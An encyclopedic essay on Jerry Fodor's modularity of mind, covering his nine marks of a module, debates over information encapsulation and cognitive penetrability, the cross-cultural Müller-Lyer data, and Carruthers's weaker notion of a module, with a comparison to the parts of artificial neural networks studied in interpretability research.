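# Fodor's modularity of mind and the weaker notion of a module used for neural networks

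## What Fodor meant by a module, and what a neural network is made of

In philosophy of mind and cognitive science, a module is a part of the mind that does one job largely on its own. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) gave the word its best-known sense in 1983. A module in his sense does a narrow job without access to most of what the person knows. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind current AI systems, have borrowed the word. Most of them use it in a weaker sense, to mean a part of the network that serves one function, whatever information reaches it.

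Suppose a patch of your brain does nothing except recognise faces, so that if it were injured you would lose that ability and no other. The patch is specialised, but whether it is also a Fodor module depends on whether it can use what you know from other sources while it works. Say your sister lives in Australia, you spoke to her there an hour ago, and you now see a woman with her face across the street. If the patch can use your knowledge that your sister is in Australia, the woman may look like a stranger who resembles her. A Fodor module couldn't use that knowledge, so the woman would look exactly like your sister and you would have to work out that she was someone else.

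### Input systems and central systems

In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) presented his theory as a revival of faculty psychology, the old view that explaining mental life takes many fundamentally different kinds of mechanism. A horizontal faculty serves every subject matter, as memory and attention seem to. A vertical faculty handles one subject matter with its own resources, and Fodor's modules are faculties of this kind. Franz Joseph Gall, now remembered mostly for phrenology, believed in vertical faculties, and Fodor thought he deserved more credit for it than he got.

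The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes the stages through which information from the world passes in Fodor's theory. A transducer first turns the energy reaching the retina or cochlea into signals that the brain can compute with. It neither adds nor removes information. An input system then infers from those signals what is probably out there. Central systems use the resulting hypotheses to settle what to believe and do, and pass their decisions to the systems that produce behaviour. If someone in the next room says that the kettle is boiling, your inner ear transduces the sound and your language system turns the signal into a sentence with a meaning. Your central systems then decide whether to get up, taking into account, for example, that the speaker likes practical jokes or that you unplugged the kettle yourself.

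Fodor held that input systems are modular and that central systems are not. He counted language as an input system, along with the senses, because understanding a sentence also starts from a physical signal and ends in a hypothesis about what caused it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*, evolutionary psychologists later applied the idea of modules to high-level thought, which Fodor vehemently resisted.

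Fodor's argument about central systems starts from science. When a scientist weighs a hypothesis, anything she knows could turn out to be relevant. Even botany would constrain astronomy if somebody saw how to connect them. Fodor called this property isotropy. How well a hypothesis is supported also depends on the whole body of belief, such as how simple the total theory is with the hypothesis included and how many old beliefs one would have to give up. Fodor called processes that depend on the whole body of belief in this way Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. If people form ordinary beliefs the way science does, then whatever system forms them needs access to everything we know, which a module by definition lacks.

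The argument assumes only that central processes are relatively global, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and this is hard to deny. It doesn't depend on an exact analogy between a person and a scientific community, which one can doubt because a person forming a belief draws on a much narrower range of considerations.

Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, a summary of the book for a psychology journal, suggested why a creature would have both kinds of system. On his account, perception exists to detect what is nearby right now, including predators, so it should be quick even if that means some false alarms. Thought is slower and better informed, and can correct the quick systems afterwards. This makes the design sensible, but it isn't evidence that brains have it, and Fodor offered it only as a reason to find the theory plausible.

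### The nine marks

Fodor listed nine features that tend to occur together in input systems. The first is *domain specificity*, which means that a system can solve only a narrow range of problems. A domain is usually narrower than a whole sense such as vision. Fodor's candidates included colour perception, the analysis of visual shape, sentence parsing, and the recognition of faces and of voices. Some later writers measure a domain by the range of inputs that switch the system on, which may differ from the range of problems it can solve.

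*Mandatory operation* means that the right stimulus starts the system, which then runs to completion, whether or not the person wants it to. A native speaker of English, for example, can't choose to hear spoken English as mere noise.

Under *limited central access*, the rest of the mind receives the system's output but cannot inspect the steps that led to it. Someone who understands a spoken sentence has presumably represented its sounds, words and grammar along the way, but the meaning is what she is aware of and can report.

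Fodor supported *fast processing* with figures, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats. People who "shadow" speech, repeating it aloud as they listen, lag about 250 milliseconds behind the speaker. Normal speech runs at about four syllables a second, so the lag is about one syllable. Fodor argued that the syllable is the shortest stretch of sound whose acoustic properties correspond at all reliably to anything linguistic. If he was right, shadowers process speech in pieces about as small as the signal allows. In a vision test, subjects matched a picture to a description while pictures appeared in rapid succession. They were right 70% of the time when each picture was shown for 125 milliseconds, and 96% of the time at 167 milliseconds. As a rule of thumb, a process counts as fast for Fodor if it takes half a second or less.

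*Information encapsulation*, the mark that the sister in Australia illustrated, means that the system cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind while it processes an input. The standard human example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with opposed arrowheads still look unequal to someone who has just measured them.

*Shallow outputs* are harder to define, but an output seems to be shallow if it takes little computation to produce and its content is fairly general. On Fodor's account, visual recognition may produce DOG or CHAIR but not PROTON, because no quick analysis of the light reaching the eye could identify something as a proton. These examples suggest that a shallow output can involve concepts, since DOG is a concept, although some writers have taken shallowness to mean that the output involves none.

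A system with a *fixed neural architecture* runs on particular circuits in the brain. The usual candidates are areas V4 for colour and MT for motion, and the fusiform gyrus for faces. Much of the evidence goes against the strong form of this mark, which requires each system to have a localised circuit that serves no other system. The fusiform face area also responds when people look at cars and birds. Broca's area, which neurologists once thought served only speech production, also helps people recognise and sequence actions. Brain imaging generally suggests overlapping networks rather than the separate regions that the strong form requires.

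*Characteristic breakdown* means that the system can fail in its own specific way while others keep working. People with prosopagnosia cannot recognise faces, people with akinetopsia cannot see motion, and people with agrammatism lose complex syntax. Neurologists have found each condition in patients whose other cognitive abilities were normal, which suggests that the lost abilities depend on separable mechanisms.

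The last property on the list is *characteristic development*. A module develops on an internal timetable, and the environment triggers this development without teaching the system what to become. Children in every culture produce single words at about 12 months, telegraphic two- or three-word speech at about 18 months and complex grammar at about 24 months. The language they hear determines whether they speak Finnish or Tamil, but Fodor's defenders can explain this by saying that the environment sets some options in a system whose general form is already there.

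A system is modular in Fodor's sense if it has most of the nine marks to an appreciable degree. He said that he was not in the business of defining his terms, and that by "modular" he would always mean modular "to some interesting extent". He never said how much is interesting, so two people could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree over whether to call it a module.

Fodor also did not give the marks equal weight. In the 1983 book he introduced information encapsulation as perhaps the most important aspect of modularity, and two years later he called it essential and the rest a cluster of properties that modular systems tend to exhibit. So a system without a distinct location in the brain could still be a Fodor module, but one that drew freely on everything the person believed would hardly count, even if it had the other eight marks. One reason to rank encapsulation first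 is that it helps explain several of the others. A system with little information to consult can finish quickly, and it can draw only simple conclusions, which makes its outputs shallow. If it has no access to what the person wants, it will run whether or not the person wants it to.

Fodor drew a pessimistic conclusion from this. He thought science makes progress where it can isolate relatively simple subsystems that behave much the same on their own as they do in place. Modules meet that condition but central systems don't, so he suspected that modules might be the only cognitive systems we have any serious hope of understanding. People who try to understand artificial neural networks would also like to find parts they can study one at a time, which is a large part of why the word "module" appeals to them.

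### Units, directions and the residual stream

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. Its smallest part is the *unit*, sometimes called a neuron. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a *weight*, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in *layers*, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. If x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights and b a list of constants, a simple layer computes f(Wx + b), where f is the fixed function.

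The weights start out random, and training adjusts them automatically. It runs the network on examples, measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating these steps a vast number of times. The engineers therefore know exactly what arithmetic the finished network performs, but may have very little idea why that arithmetic produces a good translation or a correct label for a photograph.

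The list of a layer's activations on one input is called an *activation vector*. For a layer of a thousand units, this vector is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A *direction* in that space gives each unit a fixed weight, and the reading along the direction is the weighted sum of the activations. For example, if a layer has two units with activations 5 and 10, and a direction weights them by 0.6 and 0.8, the reading is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. A network may represent a piece of information, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, as a reading along a direction, without any single unit that represents it. A *subspace* is formed by combining a few directions. Three independent directions in the thousand-unit layer form a three-dimensional subspace, and all thousand units may contribute a little to it. So a "part" of a network need not be a distinct group of units.

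Nearly all large language models use a design called the *transformer*, which cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. In each layer, an attention step carries information from one token's position to another's, and a second step processes the vector at each position separately. Each step computes a change g(x) and adds it to the old vector x, so the new vector is x + g(x). The running total is called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, and what an early layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

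*Interpretability* is research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal workings. Fodor would have seen the point of it, since he observed that two machines can give the same answer to every sum even though one adds in a single basic operation, perhaps by measuring a voltage, and the other takes many smaller steps. You may not be able to tell which machine you have from the outside, but Fodor thought you certainly ought to be able to tell by looking inside.

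One of the field's main tools is *ablation*, in which researchers remove part of a network, or set it to zero, and see which abilities suffer. The result depends on which part they choose. In the two-unit layer, zeroing the first unit leaves activations of 0 and 10, and the reading along the direction only falls from 11 to 8. To ablate the direction, researchers subtract 11 × 0.6 from the first activation and 11 × 0.8 from the second. The activations are then −1.6 and 1.2, so the reading is zero even though both units are still active. A researcher who ablated units one by one could easily miss a function that depends on a direction.

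### Which marks have a counterpart in a network

Of Fodor's criteria, characteristic breakdown carries over best to neural networks. Ablating part of a network is like a stroke damaging part of a brain, except that the experimenter chooses the part, can undo the damage, and can repeat the test on identical copies. Both versions of domain specificity carry over too. Researchers can record which inputs activate a part, and they can ablate it and record which abilities are lost. The two measurements may disagree, because a part can respond strongly to faces even if the network can recognise faces without it.

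In a neural network, the counterpart of Fodor's fixed neural architecture is a function's location in the network, if directions and subspaces count as locations. The problem with the fusiform gyrus then returns in a new form, because functions that share all their units might still occupy separate subspaces. Encapsulation also applies to networks, since one can ask whether information held elsewhere in the network changes what a given part computes. A transformer's wiring alone gives little reason to expect encapsulation, because all the layers share one residual stream.

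Limited central access is harder to apply to neural networks, because it assumes a central system with limited access to the module's processing. A network that only sorts photographs into categories has no beliefs separate from its visual processing, and makes no reports. A language model does at least produce statements about its own workings, so it makes some sense to ask how much access it has to them. Shallowness corresponds loosely to the number of layers needed to produce an output and how specific that output is.

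Mandatory operation and speed have counterparts in neural networks, but they are almost useless for identifying modules because every part of a network shares them. An ordinary network puts every input through every layer with the same amount of arithmetic, so all its parts are equally mandatory and, layer for layer, about equally fast. Some large models send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, but that routing is also automatic.

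Characteristic development has no real counterpart in neural networks. Engineers fix some structure in advance, such as the number of layers, but the weights start out random and no region is reserved for faces or grammar. Even if networks acquired the same abilities in the same order across several training runs, this apparent developmental timetable would depend heavily on the data and the training procedure, whereas Fodor meant one that comes from within.

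Fodor also saw a link between this mark and the neural one. He reasoned that if experience builds our mental faculties, the brain should start out diffuse and much the same all over, and it "would be astonishing" if learning then produced specialised neural structures on a large scale. He granted that this was possible in principle. An untrained neural network is in roughly the condition he described, so anyone who searches a trained one for specialised parts is looking for the outcome he thought unlikely.

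## Information encapsulation

While it processes an input, a fully encapsulated system can use only that input and the information it already stores. Systems can be encapsulated to different degrees.

### Fodor's parser

Fodor's clearest example is a parser, a system that recovers the structure of a sentence from its sound. Suppose a colleague tells you, "Your dog ate my sandwich," and you don't have a dog. Your inner ear converts the sound into signals, which are the parser's input. The parser also has its own database, a grammar of English that describes the types of word and sentence the language allows. It uses the signals and the grammar to infer that the speaker probably intended to utter a sentence with "your dog" as its subject and "ate" as its verb. The parser then outputs this description of the sentence to your central systems.

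In a 1984 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Fodor allowed the parser to use information from the ear and the grammar "and nothing else". If a colleague says something about your dog, the parser therefore can't use the fact that you have no dog, or that she often mixes you up with someone else. You hear the sentence as she spoke it and only then conclude that it is false. A parser that could consult your beliefs might replace "dog" with a similar-sounding word that made the sentence more plausible. This would sometimes correct a mishearing, but it would also make unexpected sentences harder to hear.

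The definition of encapsulation only works if "input" has a narrow meaning. Suppose a parser stopped halfway through a sentence and checked your memory for whether you own a dog. You could call the answer another input and say the parser had used only its inputs and its grammar. By that reasoning, every system would be encapsulated, however freely it consulted the rest of the mind. So information that a system looks up while processing its input doesn't count as input.

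The private database can also make encapsulation hard to test. If an experiment shows that a system used some piece of knowledge, a defender of encapsulation can always reply that the knowledge was in the system's database all along. The claim is testable only if its defenders say in advance, at least roughly, what the database contains.

Fodor did not claim that modules are completely isolated. He wrote in 1983 that the data available to perception generally include "considerably less than the organism may know". *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability* (McCauley and Henrich, 2006) describes how he further qualified encapsulation in a dispute with the philosopher Paul Churchland, who thought that people's theories affect their perception at every level. Fodor wanted scientists with rival theories to be able to agree on what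 they observe, and he said modules only had to be encapsulated enough to allow that.

### The Müller-Lyer illusion as evidence

Fodor's argument from the Müller-Lyer illusion depends on the illusion's persistence. Someone who has measured the lines believes that they are equal, and this belief bears directly on the lengths that her visual system is estimating. If the system could use the belief, the lines should look equal, or at least less unequal than before. They look just as unequal, so Fodor concluded that the system can't use it. Learning why the illusion occurs doesn't remove it either. The misjudgment alone would prove little, since any system that works quickly from limited data will make mistakes.

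Fodor first cited the Müller-Lyer figure along with several other illusions, including the Ames room, a distorted room that makes people of the same height appear to differ greatly in size. He later returned to the Müller-Lyer figure repeatedly, probably because it is so familiar. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, quote his 1984 remark that "the news has pretty well gotten around by now", so anyone with a casual interest in psychology already had the belief that ought to dispel the illusion. Researchers have since shown such illusions to AI models.

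This is good evidence that one belief has no effect on one visual process. It is weaker evidence that the belief cannot reach the process, because the process might have access to the belief but give it very little weight when the signals from the eyes are clear.

### What encapsulation would explain

Encapsulation makes input systems mandatory and their outputs shallow, and it is also supposed to account for much of their speed. To identify an object, a system has to check whether the object's features fit a hypothesis about what it is. An encapsulated system has fewer features to check and considers only a stereotyped range of hypotheses. Fodor also attributed some of the speed to mandatory operation, presumably because a system that starts automatically isn't delayed by a decision about whether to start.

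Butterfill (2007), in *What are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development?*, doubts that encapsulation can explain everything it is used to explain. One of his examples is a 1986 study in which the psychologist Ken Cheng found that disoriented rats use only geometric cues, such as the shape of their surroundings, to work out where they are. If the geometry fits two places, the rats cannot use other features to choose between them, although they use such features for other purposes. Cheng proposed that rats have a module for location that uses only geometric information.

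Butterfill thinks that if "module" just means "encapsulated process", the proposal does little more than label the finding, because the rat's inability to use certain information is what needs explaining. He thinks a proper explanation would say what kind of process goes on in a module and why that process has limited access to information. He suggests that modules compute in a strict sense in which ordinary thinking doesn't. Later researchers challenged Cheng's findings, but the objection doesn't depend on them. It applies equally to the Müller-Lyer illusion, because calling vision encapsulated describes the fact that measuring the lines doesn't change how they look, but doesn't explain what keeps the information out.

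### Cognitive impenetrability and limited central access

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called a system *cognitively impenetrable* if a person's beliefs and desires cannot directly influence its operation. This condition is weaker than encapsulation, though many writers treat the two as the same. Encapsulation blocks information from anywhere outside the system, whereas cognitive impenetrability blocks only information from central memory. A cognitively impenetrable system could therefore still receive information from another sense, in which case it would not be encapsulated.

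In Pylyshyn's sense, a belief penetrates vision only if its influence on what people see is direct and makes sense given what the belief is about. If you believe there is a wasp on the table and turn to look, the belief changes what you see only by moving your eyes. If worrying about an exam gives you a migraine that blurs your vision, the blur has nothing to do with the content of the worry. If the belief that there was a wasp on the table made a raisin look striped, that would be cognitive penetration.

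Encapsulation restricts the information that enters a system, while limited central access restricts the information that leaves it. A mechanism could have either restriction without the other. A student doing long division in an exam can't look anything up, but the examiner can read all the working. A committee that meets in private may consult any book it likes and publish only its decision. Fodor thought that perception has both restrictions. The Müller-Lyer illusion illustrates limited central access, because you can't find out how your visual system arrived at the lengths you see by staring at the lines.

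### Effects of upbringing

The persistence of an illusion shows only that knowledge doesn't change perception at the moment of looking. Years of experience might still change how the perceptual system works. McCauley and Henrich call an influence *synchronic* if it takes effect immediately or soon after someone learns something, and *diachronic* if it takes much longer. Fodor and Churchland seem to have agreed that a few seconds counts as synchronic and weeks or more as diachronic, with no clear boundary between them. Encapsulation, as defined here, rules out only synchronic influence.

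Fodor accepted that some diachronic influence occurs. A child's grammar depends on the language she hears, though her beliefs may not be able to affect her parser once the grammar is in place. He also accepted that vision adapts to lenses that turn the world upside down, which people can get used to within a couple of weeks. He thought this exception was to be expected, because a growing child has to keep readjusting her movements to what she sees.

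The Müller-Lyer illusion might be a less convenient case for Fodor, because its strength seems to vary between societies. In 1966 Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits published results from 17 societies, where ethnographers had shown people pairs of lines of varying lengths and asked which was longer. From the answers, the team calculated how much longer the line that normally looks shorter had to be for the two to look equal. The figure was 19% for adults in Evanston, Illinois, 1% for San adults from the Kalahari Desert, and zero for Suku children in the Congo.

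Segall and his colleagues suggested that people who grow up among right-angled rooms and furniture learn to interpret certain angles as signs of depth, which distorts their estimates of length. McCauley and Henrich report that children's scores correlated strongly with those of adults in the same society (r = 0.81), which suggests that, whatever the cause, most of the difference between societies is in place by the age of 11. In most of the societies, children were more susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion than adults, contrary to Fodor's assumption that they are less susceptible.

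McCauley and Henrich conclude that experience during roughly the first 20 years of life affects whether an adult sees the illusion. They add that this doesn't show synchronic penetration, or even that an adult's visual system can still change. Vision may resemble language in this respect. Native Japanese speakers, for example, have difficulty distinguishing the English sounds /r/ and /l/ because of the language they grew up with. If the data are sound, they count against Fodor's view that the environment only triggers the development of a module, but adults who see the illusion still can't make the lines look equal by measuring them.

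However, the data may not be sound. Amir and Firestone argue that the cultural explanation is almost certainly false. They report that the illusion also occurs in other animals, in figures without straight lines, in senses other than vision, and in people who were born blind and later gained their sight. They say the regularities of natural scenes are enough to explain the illusion without appealing to carpentry.

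They also find the historical evidence for cultural differences inconsistent. The anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported in 1901 that the illusion was weaker among Murray Islanders in the Torres Strait than among English adults. But in 1905 he found that the Urális and Sholagas, who lived in the jungles of India, experienced it more strongly than any other group he had tested, including the English. McCauley and Henrich had cited Rivers's work to support the later study, but they mentioned only his Melanesian subjects.

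Researchers still disagree about how much upbringing shapes what people see, but Fodor's claim about encapsulation could be true either way. The distinction between learning and processing is even more important for artificial networks, because training sets all their weights. If being shaped by learning ruled out encapsulation, no trained network could have an encapsulated part.

### Information from other senses and from context

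The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in 2006 that perceptual and language systems draw on outside information during processing, which would directly violate encapsulation. One of his examples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was the McGurk effect, in which what you see changes what you hear. If you watch a video of someone saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", you are likely to hear "da".

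A defender of Fodor can reply that speech perception is a single system that takes both sound and lip movements as input. A module need not be limited to one sense. This reply seems fair, because lip movements and speech sounds both carry information about what someone is saying.

The double-flash illusion is harder to attribute to a single specialised system. People see one flash accompanied by two beeps and report two flashes, and it is hard to think of a plausible specialised system that would both count flashes and detect beeps. The rubber-hand illusion poses a similar problem. An experimenter hides a person's hand, places a realistic rubber hand where the real one would normally be, and brushes both hands in time with each other. The person comes to feel that the rubber hand is real. These effects threaten the encapsulation of vision, but they don't show that vision is cognitively penetrable,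 because they don't involve beliefs.

Prinz's other main example was phoneme restoration. Experimenters replaced the first /s/ in a recording of "legislatures" with a cough, and listeners seemed to hear the missing sound anyway. Prinz took this to show that listeners' understanding of the sentence affected their hearing. But the language system might restore the sound using only its own stored vocabulary, since no other English word fits the gap.

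That reply fails when several words fit the sounds heard. In one experiment, listeners heard a sentence about an "eel" on an axle or an orange, with the first sound of the word missing. They heard "wheel" in the sentence about the axle and "peel" in the one about the orange. Vocabulary alone cannot explain this difference, so the context must have had some influence. A defender could still say that the language system stores which words tend to occur together, so that it can connect "peel" with "orange" without using the listener's knowledge of fruit. But adding such information to the database after the experiment makes the claim of encapsulation much harder to test.

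### Beliefs, desires and attention

If beliefs and desires affect vision directly, then vision is neither cognitively impenetrable nor encapsulated. Psychologists have reported many apparent effects of this kind. In various experiments, people reported that desirable objects looked closer, and they tended to see an ambiguous figure in whichever way would earn them a reward. They also reported different skin tones for equally bright images of faces, depending on the race they assigned to each face. The colour they reported for grey images depended on what the images showed.

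Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued in 2016 that such experiments don't show a change in what people see. Most of them rely on what people report, and a report can change while the visual experience stays the same. For example, people who threw a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who threw a light one. The effort may have made the target look farther away, or they may have judged it to be farther away because it was harder to hit. When other researchers told subjects to go only by how far away the target looked, the effect disappeared.

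That result explains away one effect, and others may need separate experiments. Some may come from memory instead of judgement, and others from attention, since objects tend to look larger and closer when people attend to them. Attention could explain why golfers who are playing well report that the hole looks bigger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the evidence for cognitive penetration is weaker than its proponents claim. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out such effects.

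The appeal to attention raises a difficulty, because beliefs and desires help to determine what people attend to. If attention then changes how things look, beliefs have influenced vision, and some theorists regard this as a widespread violation of encapsulation. Quilty-Dunn argues in *Attention and Encapsulation* that attention never violates encapsulation, even if its effects occur inside perceptual processing. He treats encapsulation as a limit on what information a system can access. Suppose you believe that the exit is on your left, so you attend to that side and things there look a little larger. Your belief may have changed how your visual system works, but the system has not received the information that the exit is on the left.

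### Whether perception would be feasible without it

Some people think that, whatever the experimental results, perception has to be encapsulated to be *tractable*, meaning that a creature can carry it out with the time, energy and other resources it has. Vision has to infer what is in front of you from incomplete and ambiguous signals, often within a fraction of a second. If it had to check each of your beliefs for relevance, it would never finish in time. They conclude that vision must have no access to most of your beliefs.

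Samuels (2005), in *The complexity of cognition*, pointed out a gap in the argument that a process must be encapsulated to be tractable. A tractable process must avoid consulting all the available information, but none of it has to be inaccessible. You can use a library of a million books without reading them all. Samuels was discussing a weaker kind of encapsulation, which requires only some outside information to be off limits, but his objection also applies to Fodor's kind. If a system can be tractable with access to everything, it doesn't need a ban on outside information.

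Fodor's defenders might answer that an unencapsulated system, like a library without a catalogue, would need some way of finding the relevant beliefs without searching through the irrelevant ones. Fodor thought that almost any belief could turn out to be relevant. This is a serious problem for a system that must never miss anything important, but less so for one that follows rough rules and sometimes misses things, as people do. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) discusses modularity as one of three proposals for making cognition tractable. The others are that the mind makes the best use of limited resources, and that it relies on a collection of simple rules suited to particular situations.

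Brooke-Wilson (2023), in *How Is Perception Tractable?*, goes further and argues that there is no compelling reason to think encapsulation contributes to tractability at all. Perception faces much harder computational problems than accessing stored information, and these might make the computation needed for access irrelevant. For example, if an image is divided into 100 patches, each belonging either to an object or to its background, there are 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) ways to assign the patches. A system that tried every assignment could not finish in any practical amount of time, even if it consulted no beliefs. It needs a way to avoid trying them all, and a belief about what the image is likely to contain might help.

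Encapsulation may still save some time, since a smaller database is generally quicker to search. But Samuels and Brooke-Wilson give good reasons to reject the claim that perception couldn't work without it. Fodor's defenders therefore have to rely on illusions and other experiments to show that perception is encapsulated.

### How much influence a module can tolerate

Defenders of modular perception disagree about how strictly to apply the encapsulation condition. Firestone and Scholl hold that thought has no direct influence on perception. E. J. Green allows such influence within strict limits, and thinks those limits keep perception modular and tractable. Sam Clarke suggests that thought can alter how perceptual modules connect with one another. On his view, a mental image might change a module's input without changing its private database. Some of this disagreement is about how to use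 the word "module", but the positions also differ on what kinds of influence experiments should be able to find.

A more general challenge comes from *predictive processing*, the theory that each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below. The lower level sends back only the prediction errors, and the higher level uses them to revise its model. The philosopher Andy Clark concludes that we perceive by using what we know to explain the signals from our senses, which leaves little room for encapsulation.

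But even if the brain works this way, knowledge at the top needn't affect the lowest levels. Jakob Hohwy suggests that it affects perception only when the signals are noisy or uncertain. This would fit the Müller-Lyer illusion, because the lines are in plain view and knowing their lengths doesn't change how they look. Zoe Drayson points out that each level can influence the next without influencing every level below it. A manager may influence a supervisor, and the supervisor a worker, without the manager influencing the worker.

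While these disputes concern whether perception is encapsulated enough, Jenkin argues in *Encapsulated Failures* that the mind contains encapsulated fragments throughout belief and emotion as well as perception and language. Fodor thought that belief had to draw on everything a person knows, so if Jenkin is right, encapsulation doesn't separate input systems from central systems as Fodor supposed.

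## Why later theorists dropped encapsulation

Fodor argued that if modules have to be encapsulated, the mind cannot consist entirely of them. Psychologists who hoped to find modules for reasoning, planning or understanding other people had to find a fault in his argument or define modules differently, and most changed the definition.

### Fodor's argument against central modules

Fodor's argument from science to central systems has six steps in a reconstruction based on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

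1. Central systems settle what a person believes.
2. Settling what to believe is isotropic and Quinean.
3. An encapsulated system can't carry out an isotropic and Quinean process.
4. So an encapsulated system can't settle what a person believes.
5. Modules are encapsulated.
6. So central systems aren't modules.

Isotropy, the potential relevance of anything you know, is as common in everyday life as in science. If your neighbour's car is in the drive, he is probably at home. But you might remember that he lost his driving licence last week, or that his brother sometimes parks there, and either fact would make you less sure. Nobody could list in advance every fact that might matter. An example from science is Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century calculation that the sun was too young to have allowed the time Darwin's theory needed. Kelvin was wrong about the sun, but a system that could consult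 only biological facts would have missed the problem.

A process is Quinean if its result depends on properties of the whole belief system. Suppose your wallet isn't on the table where you thought you left it. Perhaps you left it in the car, or perhaps a burglar picked the lock, took the wallet, ignored the laptop beside it and locked the door on his way out. Both stories would explain the empty table. The burglar story is a worse explanation because accepting it would require changing many more of your other beliefs, and you have to consult those beliefs to tell how many.

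Both properties seem to require extensive access to memory, which an encapsulated system lacks by definition.

Fodor thought this was very bad news for cognitive science. He proposed a "First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science", according to which the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it. His main reason was that science succeeds only when subsystems behave in isolation roughly as they do in place. A physiologist can keep a frog's heart beating in a dish and learn much that is also true of hearts inside frogs. If Fodor was right about the parser, a linguist can study it in much the same way, without asking what else the listener believes. But the process that decides whether your neighbour is at home will give different answers if you cut it off from most of what you know.

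Fodor also thought that distinct neural structures often go with restrictions on the flow of information. If every central process has more or less free access to everything, there may be no such structures to find, so he didn't expect much from a neuropsychology of thought.

### Three ways to resist it

Most defenders of central modules denied that modules have to be encapsulated. One alternative was to deny that central processes are even relatively global, but the example of the neighbour is an ordinary case of a relatively global process. The other was to say that a global process can run inside an encapsulated system, which is close to a contradiction.

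Dropping encapsulation changes what "module" means, so it doesn't show that Fodor was wrong about the systems he called modules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry likewise concludes that central systems might still be modular in some other sense, but that his original argument stands. Defenders of central modules therefore need independent reasons to think that modules in the weaker sense exist and are worth looking for.

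Later theorists' main reason for dropping encapsulation comes from evolution. The philosopher Peter Carruthers is perhaps the most thorough defender of the view that the whole mind is modular. In *Las heurísticas simples se encuentran con la modularidad masiva* (2008), the Spanish version of a chapter first published in English, he repeats Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers. One adds tiny parts to a watch one at a time, and may have to start again if someone interrupts him. The other first builds small sub-assemblies and then joins them, so he loses little work when interrupted. Simon used the parable to argue that complex systems tend to consist of parts that can be put together in stages and that leave the rest at least partly working if they fail, and Carruthers expects the same of minds.

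This argument supports separable parts with their own functions, but gives no reason to think they are encapsulated. If anything, evolution might favour parts that share information. A system for detecting cheats would surely do better if it could use memories of who had cheated before. The anthropologist Edward Hagen made this point in 2005, when he asked why modules should not have access to one another's data, except where speed or robustness is exceptionally important.

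The argument from evolution also has weaknesses. James Woodward and Fiona Cowie objected that evolution can't always change one trait without changing others. For example, the number of lungs we have depends on the same developmental mechanisms that make the body symmetrical. They also pointed to limits on how much one brain area can change in size independently of the rest. So the mind may have evolved without having parts that evolution could change separately.

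### Narrow-scope and wide-scope encapsulation

Carruthers gave up encapsulation gradually. In *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, he started from a loose everyday sense of "module" as an "isolable functional sub-component", like a hi-fi's tape deck, which you can buy without the CD player. He still expected modules to process their inputs independently of most of the information elsewhere in the mind.

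He illustrated this with an imaginary module for practical reasoning. Suppose an animal's strongest desire is to drink. The module searches memory for a belief about what would lead to drinking, and finds the belief that being at the river would. It then checks whether the animal knows how to get to the river and can do so from where it is. If not, the module looks for another belief, such as the belief that following the path leads to the river. After a fixed number of steps without success, it moves on to the next strongest desire.

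Almost any belief could be useful to an animal's practical reasoning module, because almost anything could be a means to something the animal wants. But the module does very little with those beliefs. It can chain "if" statements together but can't join two beliefs with "and". Carruthers argued that the module was encapsulated in the sense that mattered, because beliefs came in as inputs and its own database was tiny. He admitted that human practical reasoning is far more flexible.

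In the later chapter, Carruthers decided that this defence didn't work. If the module itself searches memory, it is hard to say why the beliefs it searches count as inputs rather than as part of its database. If they are part of the database, then the database includes nearly everything the animal believes, and the module isn't encapsulated.

Peter Carruthers distinguished two readings of the claim that a system can't be affected by most of the information in the mind. Let E be all the information stored outside the system, and let U be the part of E that the system uses on a given occasion.

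- *Narrow-scope encapsulation*: there is a fixed set B, containing most or all of E, and nothing in B can ever be in U.
- *Wide-scope encapsulation*: U can never be more than a small part of E, but nothing in E need be permanently off limits.

Under the strictest form of narrow-scope encapsulation, a system can use only the information it already contains. A system with only wide-scope encapsulation can also use a little outside information each time it runs. That information can come from any source, so nobody can say beforehand which source it will be.

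Carruthers took the idea from research on *simple heuristics*, which are quick rules that work well enough in the right surroundings. For example, if you have heard of only one of two German cities, you guess that it is the larger. You use one fact and stop searching. Some such limit is necessary because thorough methods soon become impractical. To check 138 beliefs for consistency with a truth table, you would need 2^138 lines, or about 3.5 × 10^41. Even if you checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton, you would not finish in 20 billion years. But as Samuels's objection to the argument from tractability implies, a rule for when to stop searching can save that work without banning outside information.

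Wide-scope encapsulation is a much weaker condition than its name suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an even weaker version, which requires only that there be some outside information a system can't use, and almost any real system would meet it. Even on Carruthers's stricter version, a system may use information from anywhere in the mind while it works, which Fodor's definition forbids. Jesse Prinz objected that such systems are not encapsulated in Fodor's sense, and he seems to be right.

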